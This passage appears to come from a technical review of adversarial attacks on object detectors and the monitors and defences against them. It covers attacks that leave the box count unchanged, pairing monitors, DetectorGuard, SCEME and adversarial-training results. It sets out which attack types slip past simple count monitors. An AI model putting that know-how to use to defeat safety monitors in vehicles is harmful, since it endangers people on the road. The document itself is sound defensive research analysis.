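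The two teams disagree most sharply about substitution. PASR counts it as a failed attack, because the patch is at the centre of the person and a box on the patch always overlaps them. Liang and colleagues consider substitution arguably the most severe outcome. For a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the patch is 50 pixels square. A box exactly on the patch has an IoU of 0.125 with the person's box and makes the person look four times as far away as they are. The car in the previous example would begin to brake at 3.5 metres.

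Liang and colleagues would be right about substitution if height were the only cue, while Cao and colleagues would be right if the car braked for any box in its path, whatever its estimated distance. For displacement, it would help to know how many boxes in Liang and colleagues' test still touch the person. Each image contains only one person, so PASR and cASR would count the same thing, and they could compute both from the boxes they already have.

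## What monitors and defences do when the count holds

A monitor that only counts boxes will miss an attack that leaves the usual number of them. Kang and Baek argue that the standard defences for detectors also depend on boxes disappearing. They tested this on EMS-YOLO, where ten-step PGD removes almost all of the accuracy but leaves most of the boxes. None of the defences they tried protected the detector, but this result is weaker evidence about the field as a whole than they suggest.

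### Counting boxes without ground truth

Researchers calculate the detection rate reduction (DRR) by comparing clean and attacked versions of the same image, but a camera on the road records only one version. A count monitor therefore needs an expected count from another source, such as earlier frames or a second sensor.

Suppose a fixed camera has shown the same five objects for several seconds, and one of the six attacks from the earlier examples changes the next frame. The table shows how three simple monitors would respond. The third monitor pairs each box with a box from the previous frame if their IoU is at least 0.5.

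| Case | Boxes | Alarm if the count falls | Alarm if the count changes | Pairing with the previous frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all vanish | 0 | Yes | Yes | 5 old boxes unpaired |
| B: wrong labels | 5 | No | No | All paired, labels differ |
| C: moved to an IoU of 0.33 | 5 | No | No | 5 old and 5 new boxes unpaired |
| D: replaced by background boxes | 5 | No | No | 5 old and 5 new boxes unpaired |
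| E: two fragments each | 10 | No | Yes | 5 old and 10 new boxes unpaired |
| F: 20 false boxes added | 25 | No | Yes | 20 new boxes unpaired |

In this still scene, pairing reveals all six attacks if the monitor also compares labels. Attacks are harder to spot in real scenes, where a few unpaired boxes are normal because people walk in and out of view and detectors briefly lose objects.

Trackers already pair boxes in this way, and *TrackShield* (2026) uses the results to defend them against attacks that overload them with floods of boxes, as in case F. Its warning signs include the number of detections that match no existing track and the growth in the number of tracks from frame to frame. The number of unmatched detections should also rise in case D.

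Kang and Baek say a count monitor would not raise an alarm on EMS-YOLO, but they did not test one. COCO consists of unrelated photographs, so it has no earlier frames to supply an expected count. A DRR of 29% is also a noticeable fall, which a monitor that tolerated only a 20% loss would have caught in an average image. Many images lost far more boxes than that, and some gained many. Kang and Baek's claim holds for their example image, which has five boxes before and after the attack.

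### Filters, retraining and certification on EMS-YOLO

Kang and Baek list five standard components of a defence: detection-rate metrics, count monitoring, input purification, adversarial training and empirical certification. They say the first two fail by definition because both measure only the number of boxes. DRR is also a laboratory measure and can't protect a working system. Only the other three components need testing.

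Input purification filters the image before the detector processes it, to try to remove the perturbation. In this run, the attack had a DRR of 31.5% without a filter. The team tried ten filters, which raised the DRR to between 58% and 75%. JPEG compression gave the highest mAP under attack, 0.249.

Kang and Baek conclude that filtering makes the failure visible but restores nothing, though the second claim is too harsh. In their main test, JPEG compression raised the attacked mAP about sixfold, from 0.042 without a filter to almost half of the clean score of 0.528.

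The extra loss of boxes from filtering could help detect attacks. For every 100 boxes on clean images, about 68 remained after the attack and 25 to 42 after filtering, so the filters removed 39% to 64% of the boxes on attacked images. If a filter removed far fewer boxes from clean images, an operator could run the detector with and without it and treat a large difference in box count as a sign of an attack.

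Researchers have used such comparisons before. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) adapted one called FeatureSqueeze to individual regions of an image. FeatureSqueeze reduces the number of colours, smooths the image and checks whether the prediction changes. Kang and Baek cite the FeatureSqueeze paper for their filters but judge them only by the filtered output.

For adversarial training, they trained EMS-YOLO on images attacked with PGD at five learning rates, which set how much each update changes the weights. At the highest rate, clean mAP fell to nearly zero within three epochs (passes through the training images). A rate ten times lower gave these results:

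| Epoch | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Share of clean mAP left under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 50% |

Over the 20 epochs, the Quality Corruption Index (QCI) fell from +67 to −33. Kang and Baek attribute the fall to the attack now removing most of the boxes, not to training correcting them. The DRR rose from 24% to 82%, which accounts for 58 points of the QCI's 100-point fall.

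The other 42 points come from a smaller percentage loss of mAP, but most of that change reflects lower clean accuracy rather than better accuracy under attack. The QCI compares each model with its own clean mAP, which fell by almost three-quarters. If clean mAP had stayed at 0.59 while attacked mAP rose to 0.08, the smaller loss would have lowered the QCI by only about 5 points. A detector with a clean mAP of 0.04 that the attack did not affect at all would have a QCI of 0, even though it would always be as inaccurate as EMS-YOLO is under attack.

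During the first five epochs of EMS-YOLO's adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, which looked like an ordinary trade-off. After that, both declined. SpikingYOLOX, another spiking detector, showed the usual trade-off under the same training, so Kang and Baek attribute the failure to the way EMS-YOLO computes. But the same training recipe may not suit every network, and they trained on subsets of only 2,000 images. Training EMS-YOLO on the same images without an attack would help show whether the attacks caused the loss of clean accuracy.

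The last component, empirical certification, means running the strongest available attack and treating its result as the worst case. On EMS-YOLO, this would miss the ten-step result. Reporting the count and accuracy for every attack would avoid this problem, as would a formal certificate, which covers every permitted perturbation, including those that a weak attack would find.

### Do defences assume that boxes disappear?

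For the standard defences, Kang and Baek cite only work on image classifiers, which have no detection count. They give no example of a count monitor in use, and there seems to be little public evidence about what deployed systems monitor.

Monitors proposed in research use many other signals. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on detectors for self-driving cars, describes monitors that predict which objects a detector will miss, compare several sensors or look for unusual activity inside the network. It adds that extra sensors used only for monitoring aren't always worth the cost in production vehicles.

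The best support for Kang and Baek's claim comes from defences against attacks that hide objects. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) combines an ordinary detector with a second network that estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. If the second network finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes.

The second network resists patches because each of its features depends on only a small window of the image. If the windows are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

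(p + r − 1) / s

of them in each direction, rounded up. With a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel windows and a spacing of 8 pixels, that is 64/8 = 8. The network then combines the features in a way that limits the influence of the corrupted ones, for example by majority vote.

For some objects, Xiang and Mittal can prove that no single patch of the permitted size and position will hide the object without triggering an alert. Their defence reduces performance on clean images by less than 1% on PASCAL VOC, COCO and the driving dataset KITTI. They prioritise hiding attacks because a car can still stop for an object with the wrong label, and a second classifier can check the label when it matters.

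DetectorGuard's purpose fits Kang and Baek's claim, but its method does not depend on the count. In case D, the count stays at five, but the real objects have no boxes, so the second network should trigger an alert. The system would not trigger one in case B, where every object has a box, or in case F, because it accepts a box even if the second network finds no object there. Cases C and E are less clear, because Xiang and Mittal require a box to cover only part of an object under attack. Their proof would not apply to the attack on EMS-YOLO, because that attack changes the whole image.

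Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the claim. Their system, SCEME, checks whether each label fits the rest of the scene. A stop sign often appears near a zebra crossing, for example, so a "speed limit" label there is suspicious.

SCEME builds a profile of each region that Faster R-CNN proposes, combining the region's own features with the influence of the other regions and the whole scene. For each class, it trains a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, on that class's normal profiles. If an attack changes a stop sign's label to "speed limit", the speed-limit autoencoder receives a profile that doesn't fit and reconstructs it badly. SCEME flags a region as suspicious when the reconstruction error is large. Another autoencoder does the same for background, to catch hidden objects.

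Li and colleagues used VOC and COCO to test attacks that mislabel, hide or create one object. The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) was above 0.95 in most cases, meaning that an attacked region had a larger error than a clean one more than 95% of the time. The result was 20–35% better than FeatureSqueeze's.

A monitor with a high ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms. If SCEME flagged 1% of clean regions, it would raise one false alarm on average in an image with 100 proposed regions. Each test attack altered only one object or background region, so the rest of the scene still provided reliable context. SCEME may do worse in case B, where every label is wrong. Li and colleagues did not test attacks on the proposed regions themselves, so we can infer little about displaced boxes from their results.

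SCEME, introduced in 2020, checks for wrong labels whether or not the count changes. Adversarial training can also address attacks that don't make boxes vanish. In 2019, Zhang and Wang trained detectors on attacks against classification and localisation.

More recent defences still focus on suppression. *AdROD* (2026) compares several versions of a detector, on the hypothesis that a patch cannot suppress an object in all of them consistently. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for aerial car detection, mainly measures the detector's average confidence on real cars, although it also reports average precision (AP).

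Evaluations of defences also focus on attacks that hide objects. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against patches that hide people. Across 11 detectors, the average AP for people was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with NutNet, the best defence.

In a smaller test with one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, AP was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 87.4% with NutNet. AP is an awkward measure for DetectorGuard, which responds to a missing object with an alert rather than a new box.

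Zheng and colleagues evaluate hiding attacks separately from attacks that create false objects. Their results still do not distinguish a person the detector missed from one it found but boxed badly, because AP counts both as missed.

In their tests with printed patches, PAD, a defence that finds patches and removes them from the image, tended to mistake people for patches. Measuring lost and misplaced boxes separately would show how often this made people disappear from the output.

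Kang and Baek are therefore right that much of this work concentrates on lost objects. But this focus is a choice about which attack to stop first, and it doesn't mean that count and accuracy always fall together.

### Training on attacks with different aims

Training on several kinds of attack prepares a detector more directly for wrong boxes as well as missing ones. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned a YOLOv3 model, pretrained on COCO, on attacked VOC photographs, using both single attacks and mixtures. The best mixture combined OSFD with EBAD, a mislabelling attack. They describe OSFD as spatial and EBAD as semantic, although OSFD also damages classification.

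The table gives mAP@50 in per cent. EBAD and CAA are at their strongest settings in these tests (50 and 30), and the OSFD images come from YOLOv3:

| Training images | No attack | OSFD | EBAD | CAA | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
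| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

The model trained on the mixture averages 69.7% mAP across all eight attack settings, compared with 67.0% for the model trained on OSFD, the best single attack. It has no serious weakness among the attacks tested, and it does better against CAA than the model trained on CAA, though the mixture doesn't include CAA. Training on OSFD, EBAD or Phantom Sponges alone gives slightly or clearly better protection against that attack.

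The separate scores for position (AP_loc) and class (classification success ratio, or CSR) help to explain this. Training on equal shares of OSFD and EBAD, rather than on OSFD alone, raised CSR against EBAD from 62.7% to 73.7% and AP_loc from 66.6% to 72.5%. Compared with training on EBAD alone, the same mixture raised AP_loc against OSFD from 57.5% to 72.6% and CSR from 66.4% to 77.3%. The EBAD images therefore improved labels more than boxes, and the reverse was true of the OSFD images.

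Faster R-CNN showed a similar pattern. Training on EBAD alone gave an mAP of 33.7% against OSFD images computed on that detector, while the mixture with 75% OSFD gave 65.8%. Against EBAD, training on OSFD gave 51.5% and the mixture gave 62.1%.

Winter and colleagues also tried adding clean images to the training set, but this usually reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. Reducing the share of CAA images from 100% to 25% raised YOLOv3's clean mAP by 2 points but lowered its mAP against OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0%.

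YOLOv3 lost only 2.8 points of clean mAP after mixed training, whereas EMS-YOLO lost most of its clean accuracy. The two experiments are hard to compare, and nobody seems to have tried mixed training on EMS-YOLO. Winter and colleagues prepared the attacked training images in advance, and they seem to have computed the test images on the original detector too. Attacks computed on the retrained detector could do more damage. Neither the training nor the tests included an attack designed only to remove boxes.

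### Signals that need no ground truth

Kang and Baek found that EMS-YOLO's boxes under attack were smaller and had lower confidence and lower class entropy. An operator could monitor these changes without ground truth. However, Kang and Baek also say that the detector's output is confident and "indistinguishable from correct operation", which is at odds with these changes.

Class entropy measures how varied the labels are. If p is the share of boxes in each class,

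entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p) over the classes.

The class labels for two people, two cars, a dog and a bus have an entropy of 1.92 bits. If an attack labels all six boxes "person", the entropy falls to zero. But a clean photograph of a crowd also has an entropy of zero, as do the five objects of one class in cases A to F before any attack. Box size has the same weakness because distant objects have small boxes even in clean images.

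Clean images can also contain many low-confidence pixels. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) finds that its raw anomaly score would cause many false alarms on such images. It gets a more reliable signal by comparing pixels or objects with similar confidence and entropy.

High confidence doesn't prove that a detection is accurate either. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that an attack can cause a wrong classification while confidence stays high, and *TRIM* points out that a missed object may leave no box whose confidence can be checked. In cases B and D, all five boxes could still have a confidence of 0.9.

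Kang and Baek base their argument against fixed thresholds on the QCI of individual images, but a monitor would set its threshold on confidence, box size or entropy. How well that threshold works depends on whether those signals separate attacked images from clean ones, however severe the damage is.

Kang and Baek call their analysis of these signals preliminary and do not offer a working monitor. A proper test would set the thresholds on clean images, then measure how many attacked images trigger an alarm and how many unattacked foggy, dark or crowded images also trigger one. The false alarm rate has to be very low, because at 30 frames per second, wrongly flagging 1% of frames means a false alarm about every three seconds. Using several frames together might help, but according to *TRIM*, earlier monitors of this kind generally treat each frame separately.

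Another approach estimates the detector's accuracy directly. Developers commonly choose a confidence threshold that balances precision and recall on labelled images, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains. But the same threshold can give very different results in fog or with a blurred lens.

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) trains a monitor to estimate those changes. The method alters labelled images in ways that keep their annotations valid, runs the unchanged detector on them and records its precision, recall and false alarms at each threshold. The monitor learns to predict these values for new, unlabelled images.

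A monitor that estimated precision well could flag cases B, C and D, because precision is zero in all three. However, the method is described for blur, noise and fog, and adversarial attacks may affect a detector quite differently. To test the monitor on attacks, researchers could add attacked images to its training set and then evaluate it on kinds of attack left out of that set.
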